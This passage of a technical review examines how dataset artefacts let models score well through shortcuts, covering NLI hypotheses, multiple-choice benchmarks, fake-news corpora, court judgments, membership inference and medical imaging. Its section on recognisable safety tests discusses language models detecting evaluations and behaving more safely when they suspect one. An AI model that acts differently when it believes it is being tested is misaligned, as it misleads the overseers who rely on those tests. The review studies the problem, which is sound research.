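Removing the differences in compression and size from the training data raised accuracy on images from other generators by more than 11 percentage points for two network designs. Size probably explains much of the original detectors' poor transfer between generators. The compression difference is the same for all eight generators, so a detector that relied on it alone should have transferred well within GenImage, whereas a rule based on 128-pixel images is of little use for 1,024-pixel ones. Grommelt and colleagues also found that the original detectors tended to transfer better between generators with similar output sizes.

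The compression shortcut would fail outside the dataset, because social media platforms routinely compress uploads, including generated images. Some later studies therefore control for it. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports separate results for collections with compressed and uncompressed photographs. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) re-saves GenImage's generated images at a JPEG quality close to that of the photographs, and also tests on a collection in which neither kind is compressed. Some of its tests use images generated from automatic descriptions of real photographs, so that a detector cannot tell the two apart by subject.

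## Text datasets: annotators' habits, publishers and dates

The wording of a text often indicates who wrote it, why and when. Using these clues, some classifiers have scored well on reasoning tests without seeing the question, and others have seemed to detect what a language model was trained on without querying the model.

### Sentences written to order

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction). One of the largest collections, SNLI, has about 550,000 pairs. Its creators took the premises from captions of Flickr photographs and paid crowd workers to write one hypothesis of each kind for every caption.

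*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, workers often used "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out most activities. The word "cat" also suggests a contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. For neutral hypotheses, workers added a reason or an adjective that the caption neither confirms nor excludes. These additions made neutral hypotheses longer, and half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral. For entailed hypotheses, workers tended to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

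Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later collection with premises from several genres, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

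Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their classifier did better than always choosing the most common label on six of them. The largest relative gain was on SNLI, where its accuracy was 69.0%, about twice that baseline. It did no better than the baseline on three of the five datasets where people had only judged ready-made pairs. Having people write the hypotheses therefore seems to be a major cause, but it cannot be the only one, because the classifier also scored 86.6%, against a baseline of 65.4%, on a dataset that software had generated from templates. That was higher than the best published result for models that saw both sentences. Some of that dataset's hypotheses may be answerable from general knowledge. For example, one states that a judge was aware of a dismissal, which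 is likely whatever the premise says.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models that saw both sentences also used these cues. They divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. Three leading models of the time scored 92% to 93% on SNLI's easy pairs and 69% to 73% on its hard ones. They concluded that the models relied heavily on the artefacts. The gap is consistent with that, but hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. The hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard pair wrong by definition, so a model that gets about 70% of them right must be making some use of the premise.

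Editing the cues out of the text is a more direct test. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report that the odds of a contradiction in MultiNLI are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it are. The researchers had a language model remove such cues while keeping the relationship between the sentences, and measured how much a classifier's prediction changed. They found that BERT relied on nine of ten cues, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same pairs, relied on six. RoBERTa ignored contradiction cues that BERT used. When they tested classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, they found cues in the data but none that the classifiers used. The edits sometimes removed several cues at once, so the effect of any single cue is less certain than the overall result.

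The problem remains when a language model replaces the crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI that scored 72% on SNLI's test pairs and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4. GPT-4's writing apparently contains many of the same patterns as the crowd workers', and they appear more consistently.

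### Answering without the question

Natural language inference is no longer a main test of language models. Many current benchmarks are multiple-choice, though, and their wrong answers also have to be produced. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the choices alone. The last column of the table corrects for guessing. If a model can identify the right answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, with a chance c of being right, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)c. The column gives the k that would produce the model's measured accuracy.

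| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the choices alone | Equivalent share of answers known |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

MMLU-Pro has ten choices per question instead of four, so guesses are right less often. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the added wrong answers, and these seem to be easier to tell from the right one. TruthfulQA's developers had cut each question to two choices after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out of four often worked. The classifier still scored 83%, so the remaining wrong answers differ from the right ones in some general way.

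These scores show what a classifier can learn from the answer choices alone, and a model that is also given the question may not use the same cues. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given the choices without the question.

Stronger models can do well without any such training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the choices from three benchmarks. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning included some crude tricks. For a question about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, correctly, because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers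 replaced the engine with a gas stove, the trick stopped working.

More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to infer the missing question. When a model tried to infer an ARC question, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question is not always a flaw, because inferring the question takes knowledge that the benchmark is meant to test. However, the written reasoning may not reflect how the models reached their answers, and the researchers could not rule out that some models had seen the questions in training.

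Medical benchmarks raise the same doubt. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of 12 models reconstructed about 25% of hidden medical questions from their four answer choices. Models that reconstructed more questions tended to score higher on the ordinary test. Memory could produce this pattern, but so could knowledge, because a model that knows more medicine can better guess the question from a list of four drugs.

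A multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how well a model will answer a user's question when no choices are given. In the medical study, smaller models trailed their larger counterparts by 10.1 points with choices and 13.4 points without them. Chandak and colleagues compared one model's results on multiple-choice mathematics problems with its results on the same problems without choices. Agreement was only 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, mostly because the model picked the correct choice for problems it could not solve without seeing the choices.

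### Answering without the image

Models can also answer some questions about images from the text alone. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models on visual benchmarks with the images removed, and every model kept more than half of its score on every benchmark. Part of what remained came from guessing, since a model that picks at random among four choices scores 25%, but scores on these benchmarks are still weak evidence of visual ability.

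A model may answer questions about an image correctly without seeing it, either because of what it already knows or because of patterns in the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated these two causes in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*. They divided each benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every part had been used for testing. The model's score before this training measures what it could answer from general knowledge, and the increase after training measures what it learned from the benchmark.

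| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other parts | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (university-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use template-generated questions whose answers are unevenly distributed. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, "books" is the correct answer in 60 of the 64 where it is an option. On MMMU, the text-only model learned almost nothing from the other questions, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this score mostly to knowledge from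 pretraining.

Patterns like these can make training look more useful than it is. The researchers fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions generated from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so nearly all of its apparent progress in spatial reasoning could have come from learning which answers are common.

### Fake news from different publishers

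In the benchmarks above, models can guess answers from how people or software wrote the items. In other collections, they can guess labels from where the items came from, as with the COVID-19 X-rays. A widely used fake-news corpus combines 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined what these classifiers could be detecting.

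A classifier given only the "subject" field had an F1 score of 1.000, because real articles are labelled "politicsNews" or "worldnews" and fake ones have one of six other labels. The agency's name appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. By the formula used for the hospitals, classifying articles by that word alone would give an AUC of ½(1 + 0.9996 − 0.0079) = 0.996. About 19% of the test articles in a random split were exact copies of training articles.

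When Verma removed the subject field, the agency's name and the duplicates, F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words as well still left it at 0.926. The remaining clues were spread across the publishers' house styles, so no short list of forbidden words could remove them all. "Said" and the names of weekdays pointed to Reuters, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to the other sites.

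To test whether the classifiers worked on unfamiliar subjects, Verma trained them on some subjects and tested them on others. The share of fake articles also fell, from 46% to 12%. This lowers F1 even if the classifier recognises each class as well as before, because there are more real articles to flag by mistake for each fake one. Verma therefore also calculated F1 after randomly removing real articles to restore the original share. The table compares the best of four simple classifiers based on word counts with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model.

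| | Word counts | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| F1, random split | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| F1, new subjects | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| F1, new subjects, with the original share of fake articles | 0.943 | 0.689 |

Most of the simple classifier's drop thus came from the change in prevalence. The 0.943 is still less reassuring than it looks, because the published precision and recall imply that the share of real articles the classifier wrongly flagged rose from about 0.6% to 5.5%. DistilBERT wrongly flagged about 77% of real articles. Its F1 on validation articles from the training subjects was 0.9995, so a developer running the usual checks would not have seen the problem.

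The test on new subjects was still easy in one respect, because Reuters supplied all the real articles and none of the fake ones. Splitting the articles by date had the same weakness, and it barely reduced the classifiers' performance after correcting for prevalence. Verma then tested the classifiers on LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, and every classifier was less accurate than a rule that called every statement true. LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with about 415 for the news articles, which may explain some of the drop. But the results give no sign that the classifiers had learned to recognise falsehood, which usually requires evidence from outside the text.

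### Judgments written after the decision

A text can also reveal the answer because of when it was written. Researchers who try to predict court decisions rarely have the documents that the parties filed beforehand, so they use the published judgments, which judges write once they know the outcome. The traces of the outcome in these judgments, like the chest drains in X-rays of treated patients, would be missing when a prediction was needed.

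Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals. Classifiers received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, which a language model had produced from the judgment under instructions to leave out the outcome. They had to predict whether the claimant had won, lost or received some other result. Legal experts still found language that hinted at the outcome in about a quarter of the test claims, and nearly all the trained classifiers did better on those claims than on the rest.

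The researchers then looked at the 5,000 three-word phrases that their best simple classifier used. A language model picked out 200 that seemed to reveal the result, such as "respondents failed to".

| Phrases available to the classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 revealing ones | 56.1 |
| All in training, but the 200 removed from the test | 60.9 |
| The 200 removed from both training and test | 61.6 |

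Two legal experts who knew employment law and saw the same summaries scored about 51, lower than the classifier with just 200 phrases. But when the researchers removed those phrases and retrained the classifier, it lost less than a point. Watson and colleagues conclude that classifiers use giveaways when they can but can find legitimate evidence without them.

That conclusion depends on the list of 200, which is unreliable. When a law professor and a doctoral candidate judged a sample of 30 phrases, they agreed on only 73%, and the language model's answers matched the professor's on just 53%. The list includes "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the name of a common type of claim. A claimant would know that before the hearing, so some of the 56.1 may be legitimate. The other 4,800 phrases probably include giveaways that the language model failed to flag, which could partly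 explain why removing the 200 made so little difference. The judge's choice of which facts to record in a summary can also reveal the result, and removing phrases would not prevent that.

### Dates in tests of what a model has read

Court judgments are public, so a language model's training data may include the cases it is used to predict. It may also include benchmark questions. Membership inference is the attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts each successive word of the text. Unusually good predictions suggest that the text was in the training data.

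To evaluate such a method, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). Developers rarely publish their training data, so text that appeared after training ended is a convenient choice for non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from older Wikipedia articles and its non-members from articles about events in 2023 or later.

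This means that the articles in the training data are also older than the ones outside it. A model predicts articles about recent events less well because they contain names and facts that were not in its training data, and it would do better on an old article even if it had never been trained on that article. The method may therefore detect old text instead of text the model was trained on.

Someone can also tell the two groups apart without the model. Suppose that 70% of the non-members mention a year after training ended and that no member does. A rule that only searches for such years has an AUC of ½(1 + 0.7 − 0) = 0.85. If a membership test scores 0.75 on the same texts, its result is not evidence that it can detect membership. The rule would score even higher if it also searched for other new vocabulary, such as the names of recently elected politicians.

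In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr found that simple classifiers using dates or word counts, without querying a language model, did better than the best published membership tests on the datasets used to evaluate those tests. Meeus and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year with a classifier based on word counts, and recommended evaluations in which texts are randomly chosen for training.

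The Pile, a public training collection, makes such an evaluation possible because its developers set aside a random part of it. In 2024, Duan and colleagues used it to test membership inference on the Pythia models, which were trained on the rest. In most settings, the methods barely did better than guessing. They suggest this is because the models are trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it only once or a few times. Members and non-members also overlap, since a non-member may quote or repeat passages from the training data. When the researchers chose non-members from a later period instead, the same methods seemed to work much better.

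Models can reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that occur many times in the training data, even when average results are poor. But a high score on a test set with mismatched dates cannot support a claim that a particular book or benchmark was in a model's training data.

### Recognisable safety tests

In a membership test, the researcher mistakes one difference between two collections for another. A different problem can arise in safety tests, which developers use to see how language models respond to dangerous requests or opportunities to deceive, and so to predict how the models will behave with ordinary users. If test conversations look different from ordinary ones, a model may detect the difference and respond to the signs of a test.

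In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues examined whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models to judge which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. Both models and people did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on chats.

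The way the data were collected may give a model many clues. Researchers write a test to measure one thing, so the scenario may be tidy, contain only relevant details and lead to a single tempting choice. They also need answers they can score, so they tend to use fixed formats. Ordinary users make typing errors, leave out context and change the subject. A model may also recognise a public benchmark because it has seen the questions before. We cannot tell from a good score on this task which clues the model used, just as we could not when a network told image collections apart. Some of the clues may be specific to the 61 datasets.

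A model's ability to recognise a test makes the result misleading only if the model also behaves differently when it suspects one. Suppose a model takes 80% of test conversations and 20% of ordinary ones to be tests, which gives an AUC of 0.80, close to the measured 0.83. Suppose also that it does something harmful in 10% of the conversations it takes to be ordinary, and in none of those it takes to be tests.

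| | Test conversations | Ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Model suspects a test | 80% | 20% |
| Harmful behaviour when it does not | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful behaviour overall | 2% | 8% |

The test would understate the rate of harm by a factor of four. Running more conversations of the same kind would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not correct it. Training the model on such tests could widen the gap, because a model that became better at recognising the tests would appear safer without behaving any differently with ordinary users.

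## Detecting artefacts before a model is used

Researchers found many of these artefacts only after a model failed on new data or someone happened to look through its errors. Developers can test for artefacts earlier. Depending on the test, the results may show that a model will score lower on data from other sources, that a dataset contains a shortcut, or that a particular model uses one.

### Splitting by source

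A random split usually puts data from the same source in both the training and test sets, so a model can still use the source as a clue in the test. Developers can prevent this by putting all the data from each source in only one of the two sets. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of split in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of more than 20,000 microscope slides of tumours from many institutions.

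Each institution preserves, stains and scans tissue in its own way. Networks could identify which institution a slide came from with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer. Patients also differ between institutions, but a model given only clinical details, such as age and tumour stage, had an average AUC of 0.623. Standardising the colours of the slides made the institutions harder to recognise, but the average AUC stayed above 0.85.

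The team then trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours. They split the data into three parts for cross-validation, with each part taking a turn as the test set. Ordinary cross-validation could spread an institution's slides across all three parts, while "preserved-site" cross-validation kept them together in one. The table gives the AUC for five of the characteristics.

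| | Ordinary | Preserved-site |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mutation in the gene RHOA, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |

The AUC fell by an average of 0.069 across all 58 characteristics. Networks could predict 56 of them under the ordinary split, but could no longer predict 20 of those when the split kept institutions apart. Tumour grade and the main types of breast cancer, which pathologists recognise from the tissue itself, were hardly affected.

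Keeping sources apart can create a new problem because prevalence differs between sources. In the two-camera example, a model trained only at camera A would learn that nine animals in ten are coyotes, call every animal at camera B a coyote and score 10%, even though it had learned no shortcut. Howard and colleagues therefore used an optimisation procedure to assign institutions to the three parts so that each characteristic was about equally common in all of them. This worked perfectly for 32 of the 58 characteristics but left large imbalances in seven, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer institutions had contributed.

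Even with balanced parts, a drop in performance doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut. The drop could also occur because the network trained on fewer institutions, or because patients at the remaining ones may have different tumours. Preserved-site validation gives a fairer estimate of performance at a new institution, but it doesn't identify the cause of a drop.

Developers also have to know which items share a source, and dataset names don't reliably show this. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, compared compact fingerprints of 565,000 three-dimensional medical images from 1,034 public datasets. They found at least 118,000 pairs of duplicates, involving 65,000 images. The liver scans in the LiTS dataset, for instance, are also in both AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG. A team that trained a model on one of these datasets and tested it on another would be testing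 partly on its training images.

### What external tests miss

An external test can expose an artefact only if the artefact's link with the label differs between sources. If z is the artefact, such as a chest drain, y is the label, and P(z, y) is the same at every hospital, then a rule that predicts y from z has the same expected score at all of them. Adding more hospitals would make the score look more trustworthy without exposing the artefact. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues warn that external testing alone may not reveal a badly behaved model. A separate test on untreated patients would expose a reliance on drains, but someone would first have to suspect that drains were a problem.

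Many external tests are also too small. The Indiana radiographs in the pneumonia study included 39 pneumonia cases, and the interval around the pooled network's AUC there extended 0.07 in each direction, as much as the average drop in the study of tumour slides. The width of such an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases in the rarer class, so halving it would take about 156 cases. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.60 on 243 recordings of lung sounds, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.81, so the model could be useless or fairly good. Even a narrow interval usually reflects only the uncertainty from sampling patients at one hospital, and measuring how much the score varies between hospitals requires testing at more of them.

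### Predicting the label without the evidence

Developers can look for shortcuts in a dataset before they have external data by trying to predict the label from information that should not be enough to determine it. The simplest baseline uses only the source of each item. Zech and colleagues, for example, ranked patients by the prevalence of pneumonia at each patient's hospital. Developers can similarly rank items by scanner, department or date, using prevalences from the training data, but only if the dataset includes these details.

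A partial-input baseline is a model trained and tested on items without the part needed to determine the label, such as X-rays with the lungs covered or hypotheses without their premises. If it does much better than chance, something in the rest of the item predicts the label.

Ong Ly and colleagues removed the evidence without having to locate it. They shuffled the pixels of each X-ray at random, and did the same with the words and letters of hospital discharge summaries. A shuffled X-ray has lost all its shapes, but it still has the same number of pixels at each brightness. No doctor could read it, yet models trained on shuffled data often did well. The researchers used these scores to estimate the AUC on external data:

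estimated external AUC = internal AUC − AUC on shuffled data + 0.5

If the shuffled data contain no clue, the last two terms cancel and the estimate equals the internal AUC. The table compares the estimates with actual external tests.

| Task | Internal | Shuffled | Estimated external | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five findings on chest X-rays, from Boston to Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
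| COVID-19 on X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Interstitial lung disease on CT scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Two heart conditions on ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Readmission, from discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Across the paper's 11 pairs of datasets, the internal scores averaged 0.20 higher than the external scores, and the formula's estimates averaged 0.04 lower. The estimates were typically off by about 0.05 in one direction or the other, but the average is smaller because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Guessing 0.70 every time would have been off by about 0.06, although nobody could have known in advance that 0.70 was a good guess. The formula is useful for warning that an internal score is too high, but 11 pairs are weak evidence that it can predict a particular external score.

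The formula goes wrong on the ECGs because it subtracts everything a model can learn from shuffled data, which assumes that the ordinary model relied on all of it and that none of it would transfer. The ordinary model could also see the shape of the heartbeat, which overlaps with the information left after shuffling, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. Some of what the formula subtracts may also transfer. The brightness of an X-ray, for example, can reflect disease, since fluid makes the lungs look whiter. The formula can also subtract too little, because shuffling would miss an artefact that doesn't change the pixel counts, such as a marker that one hospital places on the left and another on the right.

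### Finding the source in a model's features

While baselines like these test the dataset, a probe tests whether a particular model's features contain information about the source. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, trained probes on the features of ten foundation models for tissue slides, using 2,000 small image patches from five institutions and five types of cancer. The probe trained on Phikon-v2's features identified the institution with 99.3% accuracy and the type of cancer with 83.0%.

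As with the probes on chest radiographs, such a result doesn't show that a classifier built on the features uses the institution. Suppose a model produces a feature f₁ that rises with the severity of a disease and a feature f₂ that depends only on the scanner. A classifier computes the score w₁f₁ + w₂f₂. A probe can identify the scanner from f₂ whatever the weights are, but the scanner has no effect on the score if w₂ is zero. The probe doesn't measure w₂, which depends on the data used to train the classifier.

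How easily datasets can be told apart may not predict how much accuracy a model loses between them. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, took blood-cell images from four datasets, each with its own scanning equipment, and gave all four the same mix of cell types. Probes on 11 models identified the dataset with at least 99.0% accuracy. Classifiers that named the cell type did much worse on datasets they had not trained on, but the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the size of the drop (−0.09). Little correlation could be expected, because every probe scored close to 100% and the scores barely varied. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, found a similar result for detectors of dividing cells. Their average F1 was 0.683 when they were trained on images from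 the same scanner and 0.325 when they were trained on images from a single other scanner, but a measure of how easily the scanners could be told apart did not reflect this loss.

Researchers can test whether a classifier uses information about which dataset an example came from by removing that information and measuring the change in performance. Sharma and Tapadiva removed the three directions in each model's features that best separated the datasets, then retrained the classifiers. Macro F1 rose by an average of 0.063 on the other datasets and did not fall on the original one, so the classifiers had probably relied on those directions to some extent. The gain was 0.145 for one model and about zero for another, although probes had identified the source dataset almost perfectly from both models' features.

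de Jong and colleagues connected the institution to actual errors. They used a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among the patches with the most similar features. When it was wrong, they checked where the patches with the wrong type came from. If the institution had no influence, a fifth of them should have come from the same institution as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, the figure for the closest ones was above 95%. A different classifier might weight the same features differently, but this one was clearly matching institutions.

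The most direct test is to scan the same tissue on several machines, so that any variation in a model's predictions must come from the scanning. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, did this with lung cancer specimens and six scanners. They used five foundation models to predict whether a tumour had an EGFR gene mutation. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the predicted log-odds across scanners by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over 224 test specimens, this ratio ranged from 0.324 to 0.450 across the models.

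They also plotted each model's features in two dimensions. Four of the plots showed clusters of slides from the same scanner. The fifth, for UNI, did not, but UNI's ratio was 0.401, higher than that of two models with visible clusters. A plot without clusters is therefore no reason to skip the test. However, the ratio becomes very large when the average log-odds are close to zero, and it doesn't show how many predictions crossed a threshold.

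A scanner can also affect a model's predicted probabilities more than its ranking of cases. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of identical slides in which the AUC stayed largely stable across scanners, but calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, did not.

### Changing one thing in the image

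Physical repeats of this kind are rarely possible with X-rays, because patients would receive extra radiation. Developers can instead alter an existing image, for example by swapping a marker or covering a region with a black rectangle. However, the rectangle can change the model's prediction simply because it is unlike what was in the training images. A realistic edit reduces this problem.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents an image generator that adds a chosen finding to a real chest X-ray and is meant to leave the rest of the anatomy unchanged. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 800 edited images. They considered 93% realistic, and for six of the eight findings, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared in only 76% and 70%.

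They then added one finding at a time to X-rays with no reported findings, and four existing models' predictions for the other findings rose. With Ark+, a foundation model that was the least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned that patients with one abnormality often have others. This is true of hospital patients, but relying on it makes the models less useful for deciding which abnormality a patient has.

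These results depend on whether each edit added only the intended finding. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show other findings. A model that predicted an enlarged heart for such an image might be right. Both foundation models also tended to report fluid in the lungs whichever finding the researchers had added, which could be a shortcut or a response to something the generator leaves in every image. Passing X-rays through the generator without adding a finding would help to separate these explanations.

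An edit can test only an artefact that someone has thought of and knows how to change. However, it can test an artefact that every hospital shares, which comparing hospitals cannot reveal.

### Saliency maps

Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that seem to have driven a prediction, can be used without such a guess. People often suggest showing them to doctors, who could then notice when a prediction seems to rely on the wrong part of an image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this idea in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer (which compares patches of an image with one another) on the NIH radiographs, then tested both on radiographs from new NIH patients, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. This gave 303,768 decisions for each network.

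A reliable warning would have been valuable, because the convolutional network detected fewer than 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, compared with 42% at NIH. Its AUC for this finding at Stanford was still above 0.82. Across the hospitals, between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were false alarms.

The researchers scored each map by the share of its weight that lay on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest covered. If the chest covers 60% of an image and has 90% of the weight, the score is 1.5. They calculated the probability that a correct report had a higher score than a false alarm. For comparison, they did the same with the network's confidence, measured by how far its output was from the decision threshold. The table gives these probabilities for the convolutional network. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance.

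| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map concentrated on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The maps were useless for detecting errors at two of the three sites and worse than the networks' confidence at all three. Adding the maps to confidence did not help either, and the data rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. In Hanoi, adding them made detection of the convolutional network's errors worse, because maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

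One reason is mathematical. Some networks, including this one, end by averaging over the N positions in their last layer. The score for a finding is then

score = b + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / N

where b is a constant, n = N, and each m is the value of the class activation map, a common kind of saliency map, at one position. The map only divides the score among positions, so it is not a second opinion on whether the score is right.

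The study tested maps as warnings about individual predictions. Maps may still help developers form a hypothesis, as when maps over many X-rays highlighted the metal tokens in the corners. But if a network relied on a chest drain, its map would look reassuring because the drain lies inside the chest, and a difference in contrast across the whole image has no specific location for a map to mark. Developers still need to test any hypothesis from a map by changing the image.

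### More disease or a different scanner

Before switching a model on, a hospital can usually collect a few hundred of its own images, even if nobody has time to label them. A pneumonia detector that correctly flags 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of other patients will flag about 9% of images where 5% of patients have pneumonia. If it flags 20% at a new hospital, pneumonia may be four times as common there, or it may be no more common and a different scanner may have raised the rate of false alarms from 5% to 17%. The model's probabilities should be adjusted in the first case, but the same adjustment would make matters worse in the second.

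*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) introduces a procedure for determining, without labels, whether prevalence, the images themselves or both have changed. It first compares the new images with a reference set, using the model's outputs and the features of a separate encoder trained on unlabelled images. If either differs significantly, the procedure estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resamples the reference set to match, and repeats the comparison. If the features no longer differ, it attributes the shift to prevalence alone. If they still differ, it concludes that the images have changed, and that prevalence has changed too if the outputs differed before the resampling but not after it.

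Detecting dataset shift requires comparing both the model's outputs and the features an encoder extracts from the images. The researchers created known shifts by resampling chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Comparing outputs worked best for detecting changes in prevalence. With 250 mammography exams, however, it detected only 25% of the changes in scanner, while comparing features from any trained encoder detected at least 80%. Comparing outputs also detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients.

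The estimate of prevalence is the weak point, because it assumes that images of sick and healthy patients produce the same outputs as before. A new scanner can change those outputs, and the procedure may then adjust the reference set to the wrong prevalence. A detected change in the images also doesn't mean that the model will do worse on them. If the new hospital labels pneumonia differently (concept shift), the images and outputs may not change at all, so only labelled cases from that hospital can reveal the problem.

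## Correcting the data, the training and the deployed model

Developers who know or suspect that a dataset contains an artefact can collect different data, train differently on the data they have, or adjust the finished model. Remedies applied later in this process usually take less work but depend on stronger assumptions about what the artefact is and how the data will change.

### Collecting every label the same way

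Knowing the source does not help a model predict the label if each label makes up the same proportion of every source's data. The AUC of a model that uses only the source, ½(1 + a − b), is then 0.5 because a equals b. For X-rays, this means taking patients and controls from the same departments over the same months, with the same scanners and labelling rules.

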